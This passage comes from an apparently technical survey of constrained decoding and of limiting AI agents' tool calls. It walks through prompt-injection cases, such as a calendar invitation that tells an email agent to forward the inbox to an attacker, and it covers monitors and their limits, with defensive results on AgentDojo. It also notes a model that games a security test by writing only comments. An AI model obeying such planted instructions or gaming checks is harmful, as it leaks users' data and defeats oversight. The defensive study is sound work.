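| Categories | 1B | 0.384 | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.394 |
| Categories | 8B | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.622 | 0.560 |
| Names | 1B | 0.435 | 0.597 | 0.548 | 0.578 |
| Names | 8B | 0.752 | 0.861 | 0.597 | 0.787 |

Using both rewards raised scores by an average of 9.8 points (one point is 0.01) across the nine combinations of task and model, and never lowered them. Either reward alone could make results worse. With only the direct reward, the smallest model left empty 23.7% of the fields that should have contained a name, up from 8.6% before training. An empty field is permitted and fairly likely, but gives no information about the sentence. With only the reverse reward, the model left 2.1% of these fields empty, but its score was lower, probably because it entered wrong names or filled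 fields that should have stayed empty.

One gloss example has the same structure as the file example. The untrained model gave THE a probability of 0.82 as the first token. No permitted gloss consists of that word alone, so the mask forced the model to complete it as THEREFORE-DESC. The trained model started differently and avoided the mistake. Training can thus teach a model not to start an output that the mask will turn into a different one.

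The trained model also compared well with methods applied during generation. At the smallest model size, it scored 0.554 on glosses, while beam search and several sampling methods, most of which generated ten outputs per input, scored at most 0.380. It roughly matched the best sampling method on names but did worse on categories, at 0.400 against 0.442. Beam search on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model also beat the trained one on names, 0.857 to 0.787.

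These are all task scores. Tuccio and colleagues did not measure the distance from the conditional distribution, and there is no particular reason to expect their method to reduce it. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the highest-scoring outputs and does not preserve the original ratios between outputs. In the file example, "hold" is eleven times as likely as "delete" in the original model, so the direct reward would push the agent towards always holding the file. If the original model slightly preferred "delete", the same reward would push the agent towards always deleting it. The reverse reward might not help, because a one-word decision reveals little about the request behind it. For an agent's actions, developers would need a reward based on which actions are harmful.

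The training also has to be repeated for each new grammar. A run took 5 to 18 hours on a single H100 processor, which is acceptable for a fixed output format but not for schemas that customers write and change every day.

### Training on schemas

Other methods teach a model to follow schemas in general, so developers do not have to train it for each one. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model write JSON records, which a program checks against the schema to set the reward. The program gives partial credit, because rewarding only perfect records would offer little guidance to a model that rarely produces one. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) reports that this method worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. *RL-Struct* (2025) combines several rewards, and found that removing the reward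 for valid JSON caused a sharp drop in valid records, while removing the reward for structure led to records with missing fields.

These rewards mainly raise valid mass, which brings the masked distribution closer to the trained model's own conditional distribution. A model can also earn these rewards with records that fit the schema but contain wrong values, so *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) also compares each record's fields with those of a correct one.

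Training on correct records can improve content, which masking cannot do. *STAGE* (2026) trained a model to turn source texts into JSON records. Training raised the share of records that exactly matched the correct one by 36 points and the accuracy of individual values by 22 points. Masking the untrained model improved the structure of its records but not their values.

Adding the mask to the trained model lowered the share of records that fit the schema by four points and the accuracy of values by two. *STAGE* explains that the mask can only remove tokens that the trained model would have chosen correctly. But a complete engine would not remove such tokens, so the loss probably came from the engine used, which could not express 6.2% of the schemas. A developer with an incomplete engine has to weigh these failures against the guarantee.

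Higher valid mass can also hide mistakes. *The Constraint Tax* concludes that constraints do harm when they turn visible format errors into valid but wrong decisions, and training for compliance can have the same effect. If the file agent answers "delay", the receiving program rejects the answer and can alert a person. But an agent trained to choose only "delete" or "hold" may answer "delete" by mistake, and the program can't distinguish that from a correct answer.

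High compliance in tests also does not guarantee high compliance under attack. If an attacker gets the trained model to answer in prose, the distortion could return on those prompts.

### An experiment on a full-size model

The decisive test compares ordinary and constraint-aware training with both models running under the same mask. Kim ran it only with small models and artificial languages. Researchers could repeat it by fine-tuning three copies of a current open-weight model on the tool calls of a real agent. One copy would use the ordinary loss, another the constraint-aware loss, and the third the constraint-aware loss plus a penalty for breaking safety rules. All three should get the same examples and computing time, but researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each. The model before fine-tuning would serve as the baseline.

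The experiment should use two sets of training data. One would contain samples from the original model's conditional distribution, to test whether training removes the distortion. The other would contain decisions that experts have judged correct, to test whether training improves the agent's choices. With only the second set, it would be unclear whether a better score came from less distortion or from new knowledge about the task.

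The researchers could measure distortion and harmful choices on short menus of actions, as in the test proposed for sampling methods. They should also repeat the measurements without the mask, with a different engine, and with an action added after training. They should keep some schemas out of the training data.

Developers should prefer the ordinary model if it does as well as the constraint-aware one under the mask, because it offers some protection when the mask fails. If the constraint-aware model does much better, the copy with the safety penalty would show whether developers can keep most of that gain without giving up the protection.

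## Which safety properties can be written as constraints

Better sampling and constraint-aware training affect how a model chooses among the permitted outputs, but they do not help if an engine cannot turn the safety requirement into a mask. Engines can translate some requirements into masks exactly. For others, the mask must also forbid some harmless outputs. A few important requirements cannot be expressed as masks because they do not describe a set of outputs.

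### The test for an exact mask

To compute an exact mask, an engine must be able to answer two questions about any text $u$. Is $u$ already a permitted output, and can it still become one? With $L$ for the set of permitted outputs, the texts that can still become one are

$$\mathrm{Pre}(L) = \{u : uw \in L \text{ for some continuation } w\},$$

where $w$ may be empty.

For some rules, an algorithm can check every finished output but cannot decide which prefixes to allow. Suppose an output consists of a computer program followed by a number $n$, and the rule permits it if the program finishes within $n$ steps. A complete output can be checked by running the program for $n$ steps. But when the model has written only the program, a suitable $n$ exists only if the program eventually finishes. Deciding whether it does is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

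A length limit leaves finitely many continuations, so an engine could in principle try them all, but the search may take far too long. Suppose a model must give a factor of a 617-digit number, other than 1 and the number itself. Checking a finished answer takes one division. But an engine that could compute an exact mask quickly could also find a factor quickly, building it digit by digit and testing at most ten possibilities for each. Nobody knows a fast way to find such factors, and the security of common encryption keys depends on this.

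Nagy and colleagues point out that the same problem affects rules about code. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a partial program can still be completed to satisfy a rule, even if a checker can decide whether any finished program satisfies it.

When an output must satisfy several rules, an exact mask has to test them as one combined rule. Suppose one rule permits "yes" and "no", and another permits "yep" and "no". Only "no" satisfies both. But if a decoder runs a separate engine for each rule and keeps the tokens that both allow, it can write "ye" and get stuck, because one engine then allows only "s" and the other only "p".

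### Violations that show up in time

Computer scientists studied a similar problem long before language models, for programs that may run forever. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, distinguished two kinds of requirement. A property is prefix-refutable if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. In symbols, if a run $\sigma$ violates the property $P$, then for some $i$

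$$\sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P \quad \text{for every continuation } \beta,$$

where $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ steps of the run. "Never print the password" is an example, since any run that breaks this rule has printed the password by some step. Alpern and Schneider call these "safety properties", although they need not have anything to do with harm.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Whatever a program has done so far, some continuation still satisfies the property. "Answer every request eventually" is a liveness property, because a late answer is always possible. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a prefix-refutable property and a liveness property. For example, total correctness combines never finishing with a wrong result, which is prefix-refutable, with eventually finishing, which is a liveness property.

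A mask cannot enforce a liveness property, which requires that some event eventually happens, on endless text. Any prefix can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so the mask never removes a token, and the event may never happen.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) applies this distinction to monitors, which observe a running program and stop it before a forbidden step. A monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far. It cannot compare this run with other possible runs, and it cannot allow a violation because later steps might make up for it. Schneider proves that monitors can therefore enforce only prefix-refutable properties.

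Monitors also cannot enforce some prefix-refutable properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can recognize a violation, but it cannot stop time to prevent one. It can enforce the limit if the rule counts program steps instead of seconds. Similarly, a decoder can guarantee that an answer has at most 200 tokens, but not that it arrives within two seconds. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider's *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) identifies other policies in Schneider's class that would require a monitor to decide questions that no algorithm can decide.

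### What changes when outputs end

Schneider's limit matters less for text that a system holds back until it is complete. Suppose a medical answer must contain a 12-token warning. In endless text this would be a liveness property, because the warning could always come later. In a finite output, the mask can block the stop token until the warning appears. If the output is limited to 300 tokens and the model has written 288 without starting the warning, the mask forces it to start the warning immediately, possibly in the middle of a sentence.

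*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) describes the general result from earlier work on monitors. A monitor that can delay every action until it has enough information can enforce a wider class of properties, called renewal properties. This class includes every property of finite sequences, provided a program can decide whether a given sequence has the property.

The advantage disappears if the text has an effect before it is finished. If an app displays each word as the model writes it, the user may act on a dosage before the warning appears. Khoury and Hallé quote the example of a monitor that cannot send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then take the message back. Many agent actions also cannot be undone, so Schneider's limit still applies to them.

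Finite outputs also remove a kind of uncertainty that arises in monitoring. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes monitors that give one of three verdicts on a run so far: every continuation satisfies the property, every continuation violates it, or the result is still undecided. In an endless run, the result may stay undecided forever. For example, no finite observation can prove or refute that a robot will keep returning to its charger. A finished text contains everything needed to check the property, although the answer may still be hard to compute.

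### Permitting only what a checker can prove

A program is a finite text, but its safety depends on what it does when it runs. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever divide by zero. Hamlen and colleagues show that checks made before a program runs can enforce exactly the properties that an algorithm can decide.

An engine can still guarantee that no permitted program divides by zero if it permits only programs it can prove safe. For example, it might allow division by a variable only after the program has checked that the variable is not zero. This rule would reject some safe programs, such as one that divides by `x*x + 1`, which is never zero for a whole number `x`.

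Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one too, but that the strictest rule of all permits nothing. The cost of a conservative rule is the share of good outputs it excludes. If $S$ is the set of safe and correct programs, $C$ is the part of $S$ that the engine permits, and $p$ is the unmasked model's probability, the cost is

$$1 - \frac{p(C)}{p(S)}.$$

Suppose 60% of a model's programs are safe and correct. If the engine's rule permits 45% of the model's programs, all of them safe and correct, it excludes a quarter of the good ones.

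The model may fail on fewer than a quarter of its tasks, because it can often write the same program in a form that the engine accepts, here by adding a test before the division. A conservative rule works best if every useful program has such a form and the model can write it. Describing the rule in the prompt should help, since the mask then has to redirect the model less often.

Developers can also move the check into the program. The grammar could exclude the division sign and permit only calls to a function `checked_div`, which stops the program with an error if the divisor is zero. An ordinary grammar can enforce this rule exactly, because the function checks the divisor when the program runs and the value is known. Schneider describes older tools that similarly inserted extra instructions before risky memory accesses in finished programs. These checks slow the program down and may stop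 it halfway through a task.

### Lists, schemas and database tables

The simplest constraints can be checked from the text alone. For example, a helpline assistant might have a list of 40 verified phone numbers. A pattern for ten-digit numbers would permit 10 billion strings, nearly all of them useless, so it is better to constrain the output to the list. An engine can store the list as a tree of characters and look up which digits can come next. The assistant then cannot invent a number, but it may still give a caller the wrong one of the 40. For lists this short, a developer can also remove the distortion caused by constrained decoding by scoring every entry.

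Schemas apply constraints to the fields of a record. A pattern can limit a dose to whole numbers from 1 to 40, and a conventional engine can compute exactly which tokens the pattern allows next. Rules that connect several fields require more work, and the order of the fields can matter a lot. For example, if an invoice's total must equal the sum of its items and the total comes last, the engine can add up the items and permit only the correct number.

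If the total comes before the items, the engine must compute which totals are possible. With items that cost 6, 9 or 20 dollars, no order comes to 43 dollars. After the model writes "43", the mask must therefore exclude the comma that would end the number, but it can allow another digit, since an order can come to 430 dollars. Standard schemas cannot express such a rule.

Constraints on database queries need information from outside the text. For example, a shop's assistant might be allowed to read the tables `orders` and `products` but not `customers`. The developer can put the two permitted names into an SQL grammar and leave out all commands that change data. However, an SQL query names its columns before its tables. If only `customers` has a column called `email`, and the grammar does not let queries rename columns, the mask must block `SELECT email` before any table name appears.

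The guarantee covers only the names in the query, so how much it protects depends on the database. A free-text column in `orders` might contain customers' phone numbers, and a permitted name might refer to a view (a stored query) that reads `customers`. A permitted query may also fail to answer the user's question.

### Keywords for secure code

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to generate secure code with constraints. It required some phrases in the code and forbade others, based on ordinary security advice. One constraint required the function `snprintf`, which limits how much text it writes, instead of `sprintf`, which does not. Another required a line that checks whether an array index is within bounds.

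Constrained beam sampling extends several partial programs at once. It samples some of the next tokens from the model and inserts others to make progress on a required phrase, while avoiding tokens that might lead to a forbidden phrase. It then keeps the most likely candidates at each stage of progress.

The test had 91 programming tasks covering 34 types of security weakness in C, C++ and Python. Unit tests checked whether each program worked, and two code analyzers looked for vulnerabilities. The figures are percentages. "Secure" counts only distinct programs that compile, while the other two columns count all outputs:

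| Model | Constraints | Correct | Secure | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | no | 61.4 | 54.1 | 33.8 |
| CodeGen-2.7B | yes | 61.1 | 79.1 | 51.3 |
| StarCoder2-3B | no | 77.6 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| StarCoder2-3B | yes | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | no | 81.7 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| CodeLlama-34B | yes | 69.8 | 72.4 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4 | no | 70.1 | 63.7 | 47.5 |

All three constrained models produced more programs that were both correct and secure than an unconstrained GPT-4, a much larger model. But measuring security alone would have exaggerated the benefit. With constraints, CodeGen scored 79.1% on security, but only 51.3% of its programs were both secure and correct. A model can even look secure by writing nothing useful. One model trained for security responded to a programming task with only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities.

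CodeLlama's chance of writing a correct program fell from 81.7% to 69.8% under the constraints. Its chance of writing a program that was both correct and secure still rose, because many of the correct programs it wrote without constraints were insecure.

These constraints did not guarantee secure code. The decoder sometimes failed to satisfy them within 100 attempts, and a program can contain a required phrase and still be insecure. Fu and colleagues give the example of a null-pointer check, which protects the program only if it comes before the program uses the pointer. A rule that only requires the phrase is also satisfied by a check that comes afterwards.

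Fu and colleagues also argue that left-to-right decoding is poorly suited to security rules. If a partial program has not yet cleaned a user's input, nobody can tell whether it will do so later. A mask can still enforce the rule by letting the program continue and blocking only a step that would use the input before cleaning it. To do this, the engine has to track what the program does with the input, which a list of phrases cannot do.

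### Types and programmable checks

Typing rules require an engine to track some of a program's meaning. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, a programmer might want to forbid adding text to a number. Nagy and colleagues give the example `1 + myString`, which would break this rule as a finished expression. But the model can still continue it as `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. The engine therefore needs a record of `myString`'s type and of what a program can do with it.

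In 2025 Niels Mündler and co-authors published a decoder that enforces TypeScript's typing rules. According to *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026), the decoder keeps a partial syntax tree, a diagram of the program's structure so far, and records the relevant types at each point. It guarantees only that the finished program is well typed.

Developers can express some security rules as types. Suppose the function that opens files accepts only values of the type `CheckedPath`, and the only function that creates such values first confirms that the file is in a public folder. A well-typed program then cannot open a private file with the file-opening function. The permitted part of the language must exclude ways around the type system, such as TypeScript's `any` type, which switches off most checks.

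An engine for a real language needs hundreds of rules and the types in every library the program uses. If any are missing, it may reject correct programs.

Nagy and colleagues' ChopChop lets developers write their own checks. The developer supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of possible programs and remove those that break a rule. After each token, ChopChop builds the set of all programs that the text could still become, applies the pruners and tests whether any programs are left. The set is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite structure that refers back to itself, much as a grammar does.

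Besides typing rules, Nagy and colleagues used ChopChop to enforce equivalence to a reference program. This would be useful if a developer asked a model to tidy up working code without changing what it does. No algorithm can recognize all equivalent programs, so ChopChop accepts only programs it can reach from the original with a fixed list of rewriting rules. If the list contains a rule that turns `x * 2` into `x + x`, the model may write either. ChopChop rejects an equivalent program if reaching it requires a rule that isn't on the list.

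In tests of both uses, ChopChop produced programs that satisfied the rule more often than the unconstrained model or a mask that enforced only syntax. Any program ChopChop returns satisfies the rule, so the runs that failed must have returned no program.

### A solver inside the decoder

Some errors depend on the values that variables can have. The following unfinished C function contains two:

```c
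void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

If `malloc` can't allocate memory, it returns a null pointer, and the last line writes to an invalid address. The same line divides by zero if `num` is 0. Running `if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;` before that line would prevent both errors.

AGDecode, which Maghera and colleagues published in October 2026, excludes such errors during generation. It uses an attribute grammar, a grammar whose rules also say how to calculate facts about each part of a program. For a division, the rule is

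$$v = v_1 \div v_2 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 \neq 0.$$

AGDecode treats the unwritten parts of the program as holes. It translates the grammar's rules and the text so far into logical formulas, then uses a solver to check whether the model could fill the holes without breaking any rule. A solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist.

The solver can return yes, no or "unknown". Maghera and colleagues prove that the method is sound and complete if the solver never returns "unknown". Real solvers sometimes do, so AGDecode has two modes for handling these cases. The conservative mode rejects the token, which preserves the guarantee but may exclude good programs. The speculative mode accepts the token and checks the longer text again later. In this mode, the program is safe to use only once a later check has covered all of it.

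Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks, forbidding null pointers, division by zero and variables without an initial value. The solver had five seconds for each query. Of 11,804 queries, 43% showed that a token could not lead to a permitted program, 34% showed that it could, and 23% timed out. The solver typically rejected a token within two milliseconds but took one to two seconds to approve one. At 1.5 seconds per token, approving a 500-token program would take more than 12 minutes.

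Solver queries took longest in the middle of an expression. After the model has written `arr[i`, for example, the solver must account for every expression that begins with "i", whereas a complete statement leaves far fewer possibilities. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails. Their prototype could not go back, so it could not repair a program when a later check failed.

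In one example, the model wrote `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if `arr` is null, and AGDecode then let it read from the array. With that line deleted, AGDecode blocked the read. If the model tried `arr[0]` too early, it could easily write `arr == NULL` instead and so add the missing test. But if it began with `*arr`, it usually got stuck, because the star had to be followed by a pointer that was already safe to use, and the model probably had no candidate other than `arr`.

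Even in the successful example, the proof applies only if the program is compiled with assertions turned on, and programmers often turn them off in finished C software. The rules also do not cover memory in general, so a program could pass the check and still write beyond the end of an array. Maghera and colleagues report solver times and individual examples, but not how many programs were safe or correct. Their experiment therefore shows that a solver can recognize these errors during generation, but not that the method produces better programs.

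### What a set of outputs cannot express

Truth is difficult to turn into a constraint because the engine would need access to the facts, which can change. "The bridge is open" may be true in the morning and false in the afternoon. Where a reliable record of the facts exists, an engine can use it. For example, it could restrict a legal assistant to citing cases listed in a complete register. This would rule out invented cases, but the assistant could still cite a real case that doesn't support the argument.

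Harm that depends on the reader raises the same difficulty. An engine can remove penicillin from the options if the patient's record mentions an allergy to it, but not if nobody has recorded the allergy.

A constraint on individual outputs cannot rule out every leak of confidential information, because a single output may not show that a leak has occurred. Suppose a scheduling assistant knows a patient's diagnosis and offers either a morning or an afternoon appointment. One version offers the morning if the patient has a certain illness and the afternoon otherwise. Another version chooses at random. Both versions can produce either answer, so any constraint that accepts all outputs of the random version also accepts all outputs of the leaking one.

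The requirement concerns how the output changes with the secret. For a request $x$, any two secrets $s$ and $s'$ and every output $y$, a system that leaks nothing satisfies

$$p(y \mid x, s) = p(y \mid x, s').$$

A ban on leaking information is a hyperproperty, the computer science term for a requirement that compares several runs. Schneider explains that monitors cannot enforce this ban exactly, because whether one run leaks information depends on what would have happened in others. They can only enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a program has read a confidential file. With a language model, the simplest stricter rule is to leave the diagnosis out of the prompt.

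A mask computed from confidential data can leak information about that data. If a refund system allows "approve" only when its database contains a matching purchase, anyone who sees "approve" learns that the purchase exists. Developers should therefore consider who will see the output before using such data to compute a mask.

Fairness between groups depends on how likely each output is. For example, a lender might want to approve equally qualified applicants from two groups at the same rate. Both "approve" and "deny" must remain possible for each applicant. A constraint sets which outputs have probability zero but does not control how often the others appear, so it cannot guarantee equal approval rates.

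An engine can enforce a similar rule if one output contains many decisions. Suppose a record covers ten loan applicants from each of two groups, and the numbers of approvals may differ by at most one. If the model approves eight applicants from the first group, it must approve at least seven from the second. Once it has refused three from the second group, the mask forces it to approve the rest, whatever their qualifications. The rule keeps the totals nearly equal, but the order of the applicants now affects who gets a loan.

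Calibration also depends on many outputs. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the events to which it gives an 80% chance happen. No single forecast of 80% can violate this requirement, and the outcomes are known only later. Developers can measure calibration and adjust the model or its stated probabilities, but they cannot make a model calibrated by removing tokens.

### Eleven requirements

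The table orders eleven requirements roughly by how much an engine would have to know:

| Requirement | What the engine must know | What a constraint can do |
|---|---|---|
| The phone number is on the helpline's list | The list | Enforce it exactly |
| The dose is a whole number from 1 to 40 | The text of the field | Enforce it exactly |
| The invoice total matches its items | The other fields | Enforce it exactly, most easily if the total comes last |
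| A query names only two permitted tables | The tables and their columns | Enforce it exactly, but views may read other tables |
| A program contains no type errors | The language's rules and the libraries' types | Enforce it for the supported part of the language |
| A program never divides by zero | What the program could do on every input | Permit only programs that it can prove safe |
| Every legal case cited exists | A complete register of cases | Enforce it as far as the register is correct |
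| Medical advice is safe for this patient | The patient's condition and the medical facts | Exclude known dangers |
| An answer reveals nothing about a diagnosis | The answers for other diagnoses | Enforce only a stricter rule, such as a single fixed answer |
| A lender approves two groups equally often | Many decisions and each applicant's group | Equalize totals within one record |
| Forecasts of 80% come true 80% of the time | Many forecasts and their outcomes | Nothing useful |

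Developers can often move a requirement up the table by changing the system around the model. Replacing the division sign with `checked_div` turns a question about every possible run of the program into a rule about which words appear in its text. Recording a patient's allergies turns part of a medical judgment into a check against a list. This is usually easier than building an engine that can reason about the original requirement.

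### Proof after generation

If an engine cannot check prefixes, a system can let the model finish and check the complete output. Schneider describes an early version of this idea, called proof-carrying code. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys a security rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. A simple program can check the proof even if finding it is very hard.

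No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe, but one can check whether a given proof of safety is valid. A constraint can therefore require the model to output each program with a valid proof that it is safe. The system will also reject some safe programs, because they have no proof that the checker would accept or none that the model can find.

A program paired with a proof is another case where a prefix can be much harder to check than the finished output. Once the model has written the program but not the proof, computing an exact mask requires deciding whether a proof exists. No algorithm can do that in general, so the system has to wait for the whole output.

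Checking an output after it is generated is a form of rejection sampling, so it avoids the distortion that masking causes but may take many attempts. Maghera and colleagues note that such systems often return the verifier's error messages to the model, which can then correct its work instead of starting again.

A developer can combine the two approaches by using a mask for syntax and types, and a proof for everything else. The mask prevents simple mistakes that would waste an attempt, although it may bring back some distortion.

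## Whether restricting an agent's actions makes it safe

A single tool call is much easier to check than a whole program, which may need a proof of safety. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. It calls a tool by writing the tool's name and a value for each argument, and another program runs the call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes tool calls as the natural place to enforce security, because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them and their fixed structure lets an ordinary program check them.

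The case for constraints is therefore strongest for agents, provided the developers know what each tool does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) warns that a third-party tool can behave unsafely even if its description looks harmless. A rule that permits `save_note` guarantees little if the tool also uploads the note to an unknown server.

Developers can limit the form of a call, the values of its arguments, the order of calls, and where data may flow.

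### An email agent under four limits

Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, a task taken from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The assistant can read the calendar, search the inbox and send email. An attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com. The assistant will read this instruction, a prompt injection, along with the day's meetings.

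Constraining the form of an agent's tool calls ensures that each call names an existing tool and gives every argument a value of the right type. This prevents malformed calls and calls to invented tools. An email tool, for example, always receives something that looks like an address and a body of text. But a call that sends the user's inbox to an attacker can also have the correct form, so the constraint doesn't prevent it.

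Limiting argument values can stop this attack. A policy set before the assistant reads anything could permit it only to read today's calendar and email john.doe@company.com. No email could then reach Eve, whatever the invitation says. The policy has to restrict the recipient as well as the tool, because an attacker can keep the expected tool and change only where the message goes. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. The body of the email is still free text, though, so the injection could make the assistant tell John to pay a fake invoice.

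A limit on the order of calls takes earlier calls into account. It could require the assistant to show the user the draft before sending it, and to send only one email. Nothing is then sent without the user's approval, but this helps only if the user notices what is wrong with the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that attackers can hide stolen data in non-printing characters, and that tired users may approve unsafe actions.

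A data-flow rule restricts how information can be used based on its source. It could require John's address to come from the user's request, and let text from an old email go only to people who were allowed to read that email. This helps most when the attacker is a legitimate recipient. If the user asks the assistant to answer the attacker's email, a list of permitted addresses has to include the attacker's. The data-flow rule still blocks a reply based on confidential messages, even if the assistant has encoded them, as long as the system applies the restriction to everything the model writes after reading them.

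In the original task, however, the attacker's invitation is part of the schedule. The rule therefore allows its text to reach John, who may believe its claim about the invoice. A stricter rule that kept all outside text out of the email would also remove every meeting that someone outside the company had arranged.

### Masks on calls in progress

A mask can enforce the form of a call and its argument values while the model is writing the call. Maninger and colleagues generate such masks from OpenAPI specifications, the standard machine-readable descriptions of web services. Once the model has chosen a request type, the mask permits only web addresses that accept that type, and then only the parameters that belong to the chosen address. The model cannot end the parameter list until it has included all the required parameters.

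The masks eliminated invalid addresses and parameters, and they also helped the models solve more tasks. Without masks, open-weight models that had to write whole calls solved 13% of the tasks on average. Masking produced an average relative gain of 209%, which would raise that figure to about 40%. More than half of the tasks would still end with a wrong call, even though every call would satisfy the specification. The rules also needed careful testing, because small gaps in them, such as in how they handled quotation marks, let through outputs they should have blocked.

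*Only What You've Signed up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to defend against prompt injection. Its system, CoDA, works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole output at once and refine it over many steps. At each step, CoDA finds the tool name and sensitive arguments in the current draft and removes tokens that don't fit a permitted value.

CoDA was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while some tool outputs contain prompt injections. An automated attacker could try 100 versions of each injection and learn from the failures. With policies that people had checked, no attack succeeded against either of the two models tested. Under attack, the protected agent using DiffusionGemma, one of the two models, completed moderately fewer banking tasks than the unprotected one, about as many Slack and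 office tasks, and more travel tasks.

Masking an argument can redirect a message that rejecting the finished call would stop. Suppose the injection has led the email agent to start writing the user's private appointments to Eve. The mask changes the recipient to John, the only permitted address, but leaves the body alone, so John may receive them. A check on the finished call would reject the whole call and let the agent start again. In Cardei and colleagues' example, the constraint likewise turns a message to Eve into a message to Alice.

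### Ordering rules and stuck agents

Some rules govern the sequence of an agent's tool calls, such as a shop's rule that its agent must identify a customer before opening an order. Checking such a rule requires a record of earlier calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which keeps this record and uses a solver to test whether the next call would break a rule. If it would, the decoder goes back and generates a different argument or call. With open-weight models, Agent-C constrains the choice of tokens. Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so with their models Agent-C rejects and regenerates whole calls.

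In tests on retail and airline tasks, both compliance and usefulness rose:

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. Without Agent-C, an agent that reached the right result by breaking a rule got no credit, so making it follow the rule could raise its score. The gain in completed tasks therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents became more capable.

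Perfect compliance is also only compliance with the formal version of the rules. One shop policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The formal version in the paper accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, a thief could have the refund sent to a different customer's gift card without breaking the formal rule.

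An agent whose call is blocked may fail to find an alternative. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) observed agents that repeated the same blocked calls and never finished their tasks. Their system translates a company's written manual into formal rules, then works out which calls are unsafe and which would advance the task. If the manual requires a distance check before any travel booking, MENTOR blocks a premature booking, quotes the rule and suggests the check.

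One version of MENTOR gives this advice as text after each finished call. With GPT-5.4 mini, it raised the share of airline tasks the agent got right in all five attempts from 34% to 61%. Another version also masks tokens of unsafe calls and makes tokens of helpful ones more likely. On one benchmark, this worked better for Llama 3.1, which often failed to act on the written advice, while stronger models did best with text alone. The masking version still has to check the finished call, because it restricts each argument separately. If John may receive the salary list and Ann may receive the agenda, separate lists of allowed recipients and attachments would also let the agent send Ann the salary list.

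Ordering rules can also stop an agent from wasting time. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (Cheang, Hulette and colleagues, 2026) describes Autogrammar, an agent that writes grammars for little-known query languages. At each step it picks an action, such as proposing a grammar or testing one, and rules in temporal logic exclude some of the choices. For instance, it may not test the same grammar twice unless the examples have changed in between. If the model picks a forbidden action, the program rejects the finished choice and prompts the model again.

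Together with a two-hour limit, these rules made Autogrammar 3.8 times faster. For Amazon's CloudWatch query language, 99% of the queries the resulting grammars rejected were still invalid. But the grammars rejected only 18% of all invalid queries, compared with 56% when the agent had more freedom. Cheang and colleagues also guarantee that Autogrammar never trains on its test data. That guarantee needs no temporal logic, since none of the agent's tools can read the test data.

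### Who writes the policy

How well a limit on actions works depends on its policy, and a good policy often has to fit one particular task. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives developers a small language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule might require the agent to ask the user before a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. AgentSpec applies the rules to each action after the model has finished generating it and before it runs.

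On a benchmark of household robot tasks, handwritten rules reduced the agent's success at hazardous instructions to zero in all ten categories. Without the rules, it carried out 79% of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules also lowered its success on harmless tasks from 58.6% to 54.3%. One possible cause is that the rules can block harmless actions too. For example, one rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, which protects laptops but also prevents pouring onto any harmless object missing from the list.

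Having a model write the rules takes people less effort, but the rules miss more. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught about 71% of the household hazards, with few false alarms. CoDA also did worse when a model wrote its policies from the user's instruction. Attacks then succeeded in about 10% of the banking scenarios, but still in none of the others.

For some tasks, the permissions an agent needs become clear only after it starts work. Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in an email from Alice. Alice wants a summary of recent emails posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read email and post messages. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Alice's request and the attacker's instruction both call for new permissions, and both reach the agent as text in an email.

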